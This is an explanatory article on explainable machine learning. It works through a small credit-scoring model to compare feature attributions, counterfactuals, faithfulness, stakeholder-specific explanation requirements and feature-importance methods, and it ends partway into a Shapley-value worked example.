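# What explanations different fields require from machine learning models

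## Models, features and kinds of explanation

Explainable machine learning is a field of computer science that studies how people can find out why a machine learning model produces its outputs. Interest in this question goes back at least to MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections using rules written by its designers. Because people had written the rules, the program could list the ones behind any diagnosis.

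A model that learns from data comes with no such list, so researchers have developed many methods to explain its results. Some methods give a number for each input, some identify a change that would have altered the result, and others find a set of comparable cases. The most useful kind of explanation depends on who needs it. A doctor checking a diagnosis, a person refused a loan by a bank and a bank employee testing a scoring model may need different explanations of the same kind of model. Credit scoring is a good field in which to learn the vocabulary because its models are old, fairly simple and well documented.

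### From past loans to a decision

A machine learning model is a procedure, learned from data, that turns inputs into an output, usually a prediction. Its inputs are called features, and they can include income, a laboratory value or a region of an image. According to Google's introductory material for developers, a simple project might use a single feature, while a sophisticated one might use millions. During training, software searches for the settings that make the model's outputs match the known outcomes of past cases as closely as possible. The trained model then applies those settings to new cases.

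The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes how this works for loans. The model builder starts with a sample of past borrowers that contains enough defaults (at least 1,500 by a traditional rule of thumb, though some builders use fewer). From the credit records, the builder creates features such as credit utilisation, which is the outstanding balance divided by the most the person may borrow. The builder usually divides a continuous feature like this into a few ranges, such as below 50 per cent, 50 to 90 per cent, and above 90 per cent. A statistical method, typically logistic regression, estimates how the features together predict default, and the builder assigns points to each range. A borrower's score is the sum of their points. The builder also holds back part of the sample to check that the model predicts well for borrowers who were not used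 to fit it.

A typical model has only eight to fifteen features, because credit features overlap a good deal. A feature that predicts default well by itself may receive few points once the others are in the model. The points therefore describe how the model works, but are a poor guide to how each feature by itself relates to default.

A lender turns a score into a decision by using a cut-off. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's examination manual, defines the cut-off as the point below which the bank will not extend credit. Management chooses it by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans. Some banks instead use a band of scores and have a person review the applications that fall inside it. Two banks could use the same model with different cut-offs and reach opposite decisions about the same person. Explaining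 why a score is low is therefore different from explaining why a bank refused a loan, although in practice people tend to confuse the two.

### A small loan model

The following model is small enough to work through by hand:

score = 700 − 60U − 50L − 20H − 40UL

U is 1 if the applicant has high credit utilisation, L is 1 if they have recent late payments, and H is 1 if they have a short credit history. Otherwise each is 0. The product UL is 1 only when the applicant has both high utilisation and recent late payments, so the combination lowers the score by another 40 points on top of the 60 and the 50. The bank approves scores of 625 or more. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight possible kinds of applicant.

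| High utilisation (U) | Recent late payments (L) | Short history (H) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 700 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 680 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 650 | Approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 630 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 640 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 620 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 550 | Refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 530 | Refuse |

The applicant in the last row has all three problems. The score is 700 − 60 − 50 − 20 − 40 = 530, 95 points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

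The weights in this example are invented, but the features are realistic. The CFPB's *Understanding credit scores*, a poster from the US consumer finance regulator, lists the weights in the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States, as 35 per cent for payment history, 30 per cent for debt and remaining credit, and 15 per cent for length of history. FICO therefore gives payment history more weight than debt, the reverse of the order here. The example also differs from an ordinary points score, which only adds up the points for each feature, because it has a 40-point term for the combination. Complex models contain many such combinations, and much of the difficulty in explaining those models arises even with one.

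### Interpretable and black-box models

The loan model is interpretable because a person can read its structure and follow how it turns the inputs into a score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, describes interpretability as how far a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Short rule lists, points scores and models that add up one curve per feature can all be interpretable in this sense.

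A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow in this way. A neural network, for instance, can take millions of multiplications across many layers to make a single prediction, according to Christoph Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning. Some writers also call a model a black box when its owner keeps it secret, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term for both. Secrecy is a separate problem, which publishing the model would solve. Anyone who knows a little algebra could understand the loan formula once it was published, but most readers still couldn't understand a large network from its weights.

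Many models fall between the two. In a regression with hundreds of features, a person can read any one coefficient without understanding the model as a whole. Molnar would call only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any.

Explanations of black-box models are mostly post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. Many of these methods change the model's inputs, record what happens to the output and summarise the results, without looking inside the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argued that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black-box ones. The strength of that argument depends largely on how much less accurate the interpretable model is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cautioned that when designers call a model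 inherently interpretable, someone has to check that claim. Its example is attention, a mechanism in language models that gives different weights to different words. Researchers had taken these weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

### What an explanation can consist of

A local explanation concerns one output for one case, such as this applicant's score of 530, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour across all cases. The loan model's formula is a complete global explanation. For a black-box model, a global explanation has to be a summary, such as a ranking of features by how much accuracy depends on them, or a simpler model that imitates the original. Local findings may not apply to other people. Lowering utilisation would raise this applicant's score by 100 points, to 630, but an applicant with no late payments would gain only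 60.

Feature attribution is the most common form of local explanation. It gives each feature a number for its contribution to the output, relative to a reference case. If the reference is the applicant with none of the three problems, who scores 700, the gap to explain is 170 points. High utilisation alone accounts for 60 of these, late payments for 50 and short history for 20. The remaining 40 come from the combination of high utilisation and late payments, and the formula does not determine how to divide them between the two. The Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, splits them evenly, giving −80 for utilisation, −70 for late payments and −20 for short history. A different reference case gives different numbers. If the reference is an applicant who has late payments and a short history but low utilisation, and who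 scores 630, the gap is 100 points and all of it is attributed to utilisation.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output, usually the smallest such change. In this example, low utilisation would have raised the score to 630, and the bank would have approved the loan. Clearing the late payments alone would have raised it to only 620, five points too few. A reader could not tell from the attributions of −80 and −70 that the first change reverses the decision and the second does not. The applicant would also have been approved, with a score of 640, without the late payments and with a longer history, so a method that reports only the smallest change leaves out an option that might suit some people better.

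An explanation can also be a rule. A scoped rule, or anchor, consists of a few conditions that determine the result regardless of the other features. For example, if utilisation is high and there are recent late payments, the bank refuses, however long the credit history. It also refuses if utilisation is high and the credit history is short, whatever the payment record. Together, these two rules reproduce every decision in the table, though they don't include the scores.

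Another kind of explanation would consist of similar past cases, showing earlier applicants with the same profile and what happened to them, without any weights. This explanation depends heavily on what counts as similar, which someone has to decide.

These explanations do not establish what causes what in the world. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* separates attribution from causal effect, and describes confusion between them as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. The distinction also applies to a model's counterfactuals. Lower utilisation would raise the applicant's score, because the formula makes it so, but it might not make the applicant more likely to repay. The Federal Reserve Board observes that high utilisation may reflect a financial setback such as a loss of income. An applicant who pays down a card with money from a relative lowers their utilisation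 but does not recover the lost income.

People easily mistake one kind of explanation for another. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on home-equity credit data and told participants that it scored requests for a higher credit card limit. Seven of the nine people they interviewed assumed that the features in the smallest counterfactual change were the ones that had mattered most to the original score. In the loan applicant's case, someone who made that assumption would dismiss late payments, which account for 70 of the 170 points.

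The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 participants. Some saw only an explanation and a brief note about it. With a feature attribution, they correctly answered 67.6 per cent of the questions that it could settle. For the questions that it could not settle, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", but they gave that response only 28.7 per cent of the time. With a curve showing how the score changes as one feature varies, they gave it 16.4 per cent of the time. Other participants first practised with a chat assistant that pointed out such limits and supplied a more suitable explanation. They recognised 65.7 per cent of the unanswerable questions about attributions and 60.6 per cent of those about curves. Most participants knew little about AI, so these rates may not hold for specialists.

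### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it refused the loan because of a short credit history. This explanation is plausible because it is easy to understand and sounds like something a bank would care about. But it is not very faithful, because the short history took off only 20 of the 170 points deducted, and with a long history the score would still have been 550. The formula is perfectly faithful but of little help to someone who does not read algebra.

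Unfaithful explanations can still help people make better decisions, so better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Asking people to rate the explanations is no better as a test, because they would need to know already how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need an explanation.

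Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They erase the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or they check that similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. Each test depends on assumptions. Erasure tests, for example, tend to rely on the assumption that features contribute independently. This assumption fails for the loan model, where removing late payments adds 90 points when utilisation is high and 50 when it is low. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

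Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model always loses something, and that it is useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given purpose. Faithfulness also depends on what is being explained. The two rules above are completely faithful to the bank's decisions but do not explain the scores.

Being understandable is a separate property from being faithful. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), an earlier study by Xuan and others, found that people were likely to misinterpret highly intelligible explanations even when these were truthful. An explanation can also be faithful and correctly understood but not help with the user's task. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites Liao and Vaughan's minimum standard for a good explanation, which is that it should be reasonably faithful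 to the model, understandable to the user and useful for the user's goals.

Those goals differ even among people asking about the same refusal. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) works through a loan example with an applicant, a loan officer and a bank executive. If the bank's validator, whose job is to check the model, replaced the executive, the three might ask different questions about the score of 530. The applicant would ask which facts counted against the application and what would have to change for the bank to approve it. The loan officer would ask whether earlier applicants with high utilisation, late payments and short histories had failed to repay, and so whether the refusal is sound in this case. The validator would ask whether the extra 40-point deduction behind this refusal matches the repayment records of all borrowers who combine high utilisation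 with late payments.

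## How the user and the decision determine the explanation needed

The applicant, the loan officer and the validator ask different questions about the same score of 530, so an instruction to "make the model explainable" does not tell a developer what to build. Software engineers handle this kind of problem by writing requirements, which state what a system must do precisely enough that someone can later check whether it does. Köhl and colleagues proposed a template for explanation requirements in 2019, after noticing that people who demanded explainability often did not make clear what they meant. According to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), the template requires a system to be explainable for a target group, in a context, with respect to some aspect of whatever needs explaining.

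Filling in the template means knowing who will receive the explanation, what they must do with it, what they already know, how much time they have, how serious an error would be, and what the law requires.

### From six facts to a requirement

Most systems need to be explained to more people than the person using them. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), the engineering standard on transparency, IEEE P7001, lists end users; bystanders and the wider public; safety certifiers; accident investigators; and lawyers and expert witnesses. Developers have to plan for some of these groups early. An accident investigator needs a record of what the system did, so the developer has to arrange to keep one before any accident happens.

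Recipients also use explanations for different purposes. A refused applicant uses one to decide whether to dispute the decision or to change something and apply again. A loan officer may have to repeat the reasons to a customer, so they must make sense when spoken aloud. A developer looking for a fault needs far more detail than either.

An explanation made of features helps only people who know what the features mean. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal that cites low "income" and low "character". Most people understand income, but character could mean almost anything. The paper's questionnaire, tested on 1,440 participants, measures how well people think they understand a feature and why it might help to predict the outcome, so someone with a confident but wrong idea of credit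 utilisation would still score well. People's training also affects which explanations they can follow. According to *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021), a case study of a US consumer lender, a compliance officer with an accounting or law degree can readily follow a ranked list of features or a single decision tree, but would need a lot of teaching to read charts of Shapley values.

The time available for a decision limits how much explanation a user can use. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose a design for robots that work in places such as nuclear sites. They suggest giving less detail in an emergency, because a long explanation takes up time that the operator could spend averting the danger. They add that too much detail can delay an operator's decision even in normal conditions.

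The harm an error can cause varies with the decision. *What are the contextual factors?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples ranging from an airport system that sends people to a particular ticket counter to life-and-death decisions in healthcare. The ICO suggests that when a decision has a high impact, people will often want to know about fairness, safety and consequences as well as the reasons for the decision.

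The law can require an explanation even when nobody asks for one, and can specify what it must contain. US lenders, for instance, must state the principal reasons for a refusal in an adverse action notice. Certification creates similar demands in engineering. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) concludes that in regulated industries, AI tools that help turn written requirements into preliminary designs need to trace their output to its sources, justify the decisions behind it and support compliance checks.

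These facts suggest that when the bank refuses an application, the system must tell the applicant which features lowered the score most, in words a person with no financial training can follow, and state at least one change that would raise the score to at least 625. A tester can check this on the three refused profiles in the loan model. High utilisation lowered the score most in all three, and low utilisation would raise the scores to 680, 650 and 630, so an explanation that omitted utilisation would fail the test. The validator's requirement would be almost entirely different, since it would call for the repayment records behind the extra 40-point deduction.

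### Frameworks for stating what people need

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use the word "desiderata" for everything that people want from a system, such as fairness, safety or fewer bugs. In their model, an explanation method provides information, a person uses it to understand the system better, and that understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted. The context influences the last two steps.

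The model is useful mainly for finding out why an explanation failed. Suppose the bank gives the applicant only feature attributions. If the applicant does not know what utilisation means, the explanation fails at the understanding step. If the applicant understands the numbers but wanted to know which change would get the loan, the bank has supplied the wrong kind of information, and writing it more clearly won't help.

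Langer and colleagues distinguish five classes of stakeholder (users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators) and match them with 29 desiderata drawn from more than 100 publications. For example, developers want to find bugs, and affected parties want fairness. Users such as loan officers want to trust a system to the right degree, so that they neither recheck everything nor approve whatever it recommends.

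The evidence behind the list is thin. Most of the publications only claim that explanations help with a given desideratum. For legal compliance, the researchers cite 35 publications, none of which tested the claim. They also assigned many desiderata to classes by common sense. The list is useful for deciding what to ask people, but it is weak evidence of what they would answer. The researchers acknowledge that it may also leave some people out. Accident investigators, a separate group in IEEE P7001, do not fit neatly into any of the five classes.

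In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) classify the explanation itself along three dimensions. Other researchers cite this classification as a 2018 work. Sheh and Monteath call a feature an "attribute".

- **Source** is where the explanatory information comes from. An explanation is introspective if it comes from the same process that made the decision, as when a decision tree prints the branches it followed. It is a post-hoc rationalisation if it comes from a separate system that watches the model from outside. There are intermediate cases, and a printout of every weight in a neural network is technically introspective but no use to anyone.
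- **Depth** is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the finished model used the features. It may only identify them, like a saliency map, which highlights the influential parts of an image, or it may also show how the model used them, like a chain of rules. A model explanation goes back to the training data and background knowledge that produced the model.
- **Scope** is whether the explanation concerns a particular decision or something wider. "Why did this applicant score 530?" asks for a justification. "Which other cases do you consider similar?" asks for teaching.

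The depth of an explanation matters most when a model has made a mistake. Sheh and Monteath imagine an image recogniser on a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A saliency map shows which part of the picture led to the mistake, but only an explanation that goes back to the training data might suggest where else the robot will make it and how to prevent it. In the loan model, an explanation this deep would identify the past borrowers whose defaults produced the 40-point deduction.

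Scope is similar to the distinction between local and global explanations, but not identical. A counterfactual explanation is local because it concerns one case. But Sheh and Monteath classify "how far would this feature have to move to change the decision?" as a teaching question, because the answer describes the boundary between decisions.

For accident investigation and legal compliance, Sheh and Monteath call for introspective explanations that go back to the training data, with either scope. They are much less strict about explanations for everyday users, arguing that it may be better to give a service robot's user an explanation they will accept than a true one, provided it fits the behaviour they are likely to see. This may be harmless when a robot has taken the long way round a building, but a bank that chose its reasons this way would give applicants plausible, unfaithful ones.

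The UK regulator's framework is the most practical of the three, because it tells an organisation what to hand over. ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* works with six types of explanation:

- rationale: why the system reached the decision;
- responsibility: who is accountable for it;
- data: what data the system used and where they came from;
- fairness: what the organisation did to prevent bias;
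- safety and performance: how it made sure that the system is accurate and reliable;
- impact: what the decision means for the person and for society.

The ICO advises organisations to start with rationale and responsibility explanations in nearly every case, and to add other types depending on the field and the possible harm. For a system that filters job applications, the ICO recommends adding a fairness explanation, because a model trained on past hiring decisions might favour people who went to all-male schools. For a system that helps radiologists find cancer in scans, it recommends adding a safety and performance explanation, because the system might fail on an unfamiliar image.

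The choice of explanation depends on five factors: the field, the decision's impact, the data used, the urgency and the audience. The data matters because people can change some of what it describes, such as their spending, but not their genes. A refused borrower may therefore want reasons they can act on, while a patient assessed on genetic data may prefer to hear what the result means and whether the system is reliable. The ICO also favours explanations of impact and safety when a decision is urgent.

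A feature attribution helps mainly with the rationale. The other five types of explanation depend largely on records that the organisation keeps about its data, tests and staff, and no explanation method can produce those records from the model. The guidance is mostly about the people a decision affects, and deals only briefly with the staff who use a model or the auditors who review it.

### Finding out what people need

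Asking the users of a system what explanations they need gives misleading answers. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) describes a "why-not mentality" in which users tend to say yes to any offer of an explanation because they see no drawback. But explanations can make software harder to use and add to the user's mental load. Other researchers have tried to detect the need for an explanation from biometric data instead, so far without reliable results.

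Klünder compared three ways of asking employees at a large German IT consultancy what they needed explained about their web-based personnel system: two focus groups of six people, 18 interviews, and a survey with 188 usable responses. When people answered without prompts, interviews produced about 13 distinct needs per hour of staff time, the survey about 9 and the focus group about 6. The survey found the most needs overall, but more than a fifth of its answers were repeats. Only 25 needs came up in both the survey and the interviews, so a company that used only one of these two methods would have missed most of what the other found.

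The order of questions also seemed to matter. Nine interviewees who spoke freely before seeing a checklist of possible needs named 133 distinct needs between them. Another nine, who had the checklist from the start, named 105 in about the same time. With groups this small, the difference could partly reflect who was in them. Also, 16 of the 133 needs concerned functions that the software lacked rather than explanation.

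For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including military command systems and tools for intelligence analysis. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, although the researchers had expected everyone to want better explanations than they were getting. Four said they did not need or care to know how a system works, and only three said explicitly that they wanted to know.

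Many of the same people did want to understand their systems, but preferred to investigate for themselves. They wanted to change the inputs and watch the outputs, talk to engineers they trusted, and learn where a system fails. One interviewee, who had to present results to commanders, tested tools by changing one variable at a time and comparing the answers with a separate analysis. Thirteen of the 18 interviewees talked about what other people needed to understand, and some had to explain a system to clients or trainees.

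These interviews are good evidence against showing every user an explanation all the time, as many systems do. They provide little evidence about people like the loan applicant, because everyone in the sample had a postgraduate degree and professional experience of AI, and could often call an engineer.

Even professionals who build such systems find it hard to write down what an explanation should do. For *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight engineers and researchers at the lorry maker Daimler Truck to produce explanation requirements for Active Side Guard Assist, a driver assistance system covered by a UN regulation on detecting cyclists in the blind spot. The participants thought aloud as they gathered, wrote up and checked the requirements, using three established techniques at each stage.

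The engineers had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their brainstorming sessions drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. The requirements they wrote overlapped with others on transparency and fairness, and they were unsure how anyone could test them. When checking the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether the explanation would help anyone. Nobody with legal training took part, and the participants struggled to interpret the regulations. The findings suggest that starting with a vague idea of explanation leads to requirements that nobody can check, but they are preliminary and concern the engineers' methods, since no drivers took part.

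Asking about specific situations helps avoid both the vagueness and the automatic yes, because people can't answer just by agreeing that explanations are a good thing. For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) asked 16 people with a stake in nuclear safety what information they would want in particular scenarios. They then compared the answers with the way people explain things to one another.

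Real use cases can also reveal needs that researchers have not thought to study. For *Identifying XAI User Needs*, Kim, Maathuis and colleagues reviewed 73 user studies and found 30 properties that researchers had used to judge explanations. They then interviewed five people at each of two companies in a Dutch research project. One company's model scored business loan requests, and the other's scored insurance claims for fraud. Both showed staff the top few factors behind a score.

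Staff at both companies wanted explanations that suggested a next step, which only one of the 73 studies had examined. They also relied on outside knowledge, such as an underwriter's impression of the business, which none of the studies had evaluated directly. Only the fraud interviewees wanted a coherent story connecting the separate warning signs. Five interviews per company can show that a need exists but not how common it is, and the fraud interviewees were developers and consultants speaking on behalf of the claim handlers.

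### Does the field or the task decide?

The ICO calls the field "perhaps the most crucial determiner" of which explanations to give. But Hoffman and colleagues found that purposes differed within groups and often overlapped across roles, which fits poorly with any fixed list of groups. Lawyers, procurement staff and policymakers, for example, all wanted an account of a system's biases, assumptions and limits. This suggests that the task matters more than the field or the job title.

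Two users in the same field can need different explanations. In a worked example by Luckcuck and colleagues, a wheeled robot patrols a store of radioactive waste, taking radiation readings and keeping a set distance from the drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to C instead. An operator who asks why needs a sensor reading and the rule against collisions, perhaps with a picture to check that the obstacle is real. A nuclear inspector, who needs to know whether the robot would ever break a safety rule, asks why it can't go to a point too close to a drum. The software has to test the forbidden instruction without moving the robot and report which rule blocks it. A log of past journeys would be enough for the operator but not for the inspector, because the robot may never have received that instruction.

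The same division appears in a deployed lending system. *On Two XAI Cultures* describes a firm where one author interned for eight months. The machine learning team there wanted explanations that would help it correct and tune the model. The legal team wanted to judge whether the model covered every situation that the law implied. The compliance team wanted evidence that the model did not discriminate, and one of the documents it consulted most was a table of approval rates. The rate was about 7 per cent for a baseline group and 6 per cent for one protected group, a ratio of 0.87 before rounding that no explanation of a single refusal would show.

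Conversely, the same task can require more explanation in one field than in another. ICO compares a system that decides which complaints a luxury goods retailer should handle first with one that decides which patients a critical care unit should treat first. Both rank people by priority, but the hospital has to explain far more. The field clearly matters here, and the reason seems to be that errors in critical care can do more harm. If the retailer's system began to handle reports of injuries from a faulty product, the retailer would also have to explain more, even though its field would be the same.

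There is also some evidence that preferences are similar across fields. Barbu, Domnich and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks*, surveyed people in medicine, online grocery delivery and energy management. In all three fields, respondents favoured counterfactual explanations and graphs showing which features mattered most. But only three doctors filled in the medical questionnaire, and respondents could rate only the formats the researchers offered.

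On this evidence, the task is a better guide than the field to what kind of information an explanation must contain. The field indicates other facts, such as how serious an error would be, what the law requires and what people already know. These facts determine how much evidence must accompany the explanation and what it must include at a minimum. This conclusion is provisional because no study here varied the field and the task independently, and the robot and the two priority systems are illustrations. It still makes sense for developers to establish the task first and then look up what the field adds. The table does this for the users discussed so far.

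| User | Task | What the explanation must contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan applicant | Dispute the decision or qualify next time | The features that counted most against the application, and a change that would lead to approval | Worked example (Arya and colleagues) |
| Business loan underwriter | Make the final decision on a request | The main factors behind the score, and a next step | Interviews (Kim and colleagues) |
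| Insurance claim handler | Decide whether to investigate a claim | A story that connects the warning signs, and a next step | Interviews (Kim and colleagues) |
| Lender's compliance officer | Decide whether the model meets fair-lending rules | Approval rates by group, and a list of the features used | Case study (*On Two XAI Cultures*) |
| Lender's model developer | Find and correct faults | Detailed feature contributions, including for subgroups of applicants | Case study (*On Two XAI Cultures*) |
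| Robot operator | Check a surprising action | The observation and the rule behind the action, kept short in an emergency | Worked example (Luckcuck and colleagues) |
| Nuclear inspector | Check that the robot will obey safety rules | The rule that would block a forbidden action | Worked example (Luckcuck and colleagues) |
| Trainer | Teach other people to use a system | Many unusual cases, and enough understanding to explain them | Interviews (Hoffman and colleagues) |
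| Rejected job applicant | Judge whether the employer acted fairly | The reasons, who is responsible, and the steps taken against bias | Guidance (ICO) |
| Patient whose scan a model helped to read | Understand the diagnosis and its risks | The reasons, who is responsible, and evidence that the system is safe and accurate | Guidance (ICO) |

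## How to measure which features a model relies on

Anyone with the loan formula and some records could calculate by hand how much the score depends on each feature. For a black-box model, someone has to measure it. Different methods can give very different numbers for the same feature of the same model, often because they measure different things.

### Use, prediction and cause

People who call a feature "important" may mean that the model uses it, that it predicts the outcome, or that it causes the outcome. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these meanings by defining when a feature is unimportant in each sense.

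A model does not use a feature if changing that feature never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends only on the model. The loan model uses the length of the credit history because its formula subtracts 20 points for a short one, and it would subtract them even if people with short histories repaid as reliably as everyone else.

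In a given dataset, a feature may predict the outcome by itself, or it may add information that the other features don't provide. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor with several biomarkers, who may want to know which ones are associated with the disease, or whether a particular one needs to be measured when the others are available. A biomarker that closely tracks another can be strongly associated with the disease and still add nothing. Conversely, if two features are independent fair coin tosses and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, neither toss predicts the outcome by itself, but together they predict it perfectly.

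A feature has no causal effect if changing it would not change the outcomes. Causal researchers write this as P(Y | do(X = a)) = P(Y | do(X = b)) for all values a and b, where "do" means setting the feature rather than observing it. None of the methods below intervenes in the world, so none can establish a cause by itself.

### Permuting a feature, or removing it and retraining

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. It works for any model. The analyst needs the trained model, a set of cases with known outcomes, and a loss, which is a measure of error such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the error grows:

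importance of feature j = average of L(y, f(x\*)) − average of L(y, f(x))

Here y is the outcome, f(x) is the model's output for a case, x\* is the same case with feature j shuffled, and L is the loss. The method gives one number per feature, so it is a global explanation. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) divides the two averages instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 2 means shuffling the feature doubles the error, and 1 means it makes no difference.

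Suppose the loan model's eight profiles are equally common and its scores exactly match a numerical measure of repayment. Shuffling a yes-or-no feature then changes its value in half the cases on average. For credit history, this moves the score by 20 points in those cases, so the average squared error rises from 0 to 200. The same calculation gives 2,650 for late payments and 3,400 for utilisation. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so utilisation appears 17 times as important as credit history even though it lowers the score by only three to five times as many points. The ranking is therefore easier to interpret than the ratios.

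The analyst can instead remove the feature from the data, train a new model without it, and compare the errors:

importance of feature j = average of L(y, g(x without j)) − average of L(y, f(x))

where g is the new model. This takes more work, since it requires the training data and a new model for every feature. It also answers a different question, namely whether good predictions require the feature. A model may use a feature heavily and the result may still be zero, because another feature can take its place after retraining.

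### Correlated features

Importance scores mislead people most when features overlap, as they usually do in real data. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in every case, each has variance 1, and the outcome equals x1. One model outputs x1, and another outputs the average, (x1 + x2)/2. Both predict the outcome perfectly in every real case.

Shuffling x1 replaces it with an unrelated value. In the model that uses x1 alone, the error is the difference between the old and new values, and its average square is twice the variance, or 2. In the averaging model, x2 still has its correct value, so each error is half as large and the average squared error is a quarter as large, or 0.5. In general, for a linear model fitted by least squares, permuting a feature with coefficient β raises the average squared error by 2β² times the feature's variance (Hooker and Mentch, 2019, *Please Stop Permuting Features*).

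| Test | Rise in squared error, model x1 | Rise in squared error, model (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle x1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle x2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shuffle both in the same way | 2 | 2 |
| Remove x1 and retrain | 0 | 0 |
| Remove x2 and retrain | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the table is correct, but several are easy to misread. The feature x1 predicts the outcome perfectly by itself, so its score of 0.5 does not mean that it is a weak predictor. Nor do the zeros from retraining mean that neither feature matters. Only the test that shuffles both features together measures how much the predictions depend on the information the two features share, so Hooker and Mentch recommend testing pairs of features jointly.

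Permutation importance can be high even for a feature that predicts nothing. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which the model outputs x1 − x2, the two features are again identical, and the outcome has variance 1 and is unrelated to either feature. The model's output is 0 for every real case. Shuffling x1 raises the squared error from 1 to 3, so x1's importance is 2.

But shuffling creates cases that do not occur, such as pregnant men when sex and pregnancy are both features, as Hooker and Mentch point out. A flexible model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them can be almost anything. Hooker and Mentch tested this with simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. The first five had equal weights, and x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above the other three features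 of equal weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20 per cent larger. For linear models, the ranking was correct. In their simulations, results were misleading only when features were correlated and the model was flexible, a combination they note is very common.

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among cases that are similar in their other features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) do this by predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. They first transform each feature to follow a normal distribution, so that the new values stay within the range of the real ones. The new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features.

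However, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), restricted shuffling can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated features. In the example with identical features, it would give both a score of 0, as retraining does, because neither contains information that the other lacks. No single score measures both a feature's unique contribution and everything the model takes from it, so the analyst has to choose which to measure.

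The example also shows that two equally accurate models can rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the highest and lowest reliance on a feature among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a benchmark. They used this method to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They had no access to the COMPAS model, so they studied models that could predict its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. To reach this conclusion, they had to assume that at least one of the models they studied relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which they could not check directly.

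### Shapley values

Permutation importance describes a whole set of cases, so it cannot explain what produced an applicant's score of 530. Shapley values can be calculated for a single case. They require the model, the case and a reference case, but no outcomes, so they describe what the model did without showing whether it was right.

Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. With d features in total, the Shapley value of feature j is

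φ(j) = sum over all sets S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. The formula therefore averages the change that j makes over every order.

For the loan applicant, the reference is U = L = H = 0, with a score of 700. The three features can be added in six orders. Each row of the table shows how many points each feature takes off when it is added.

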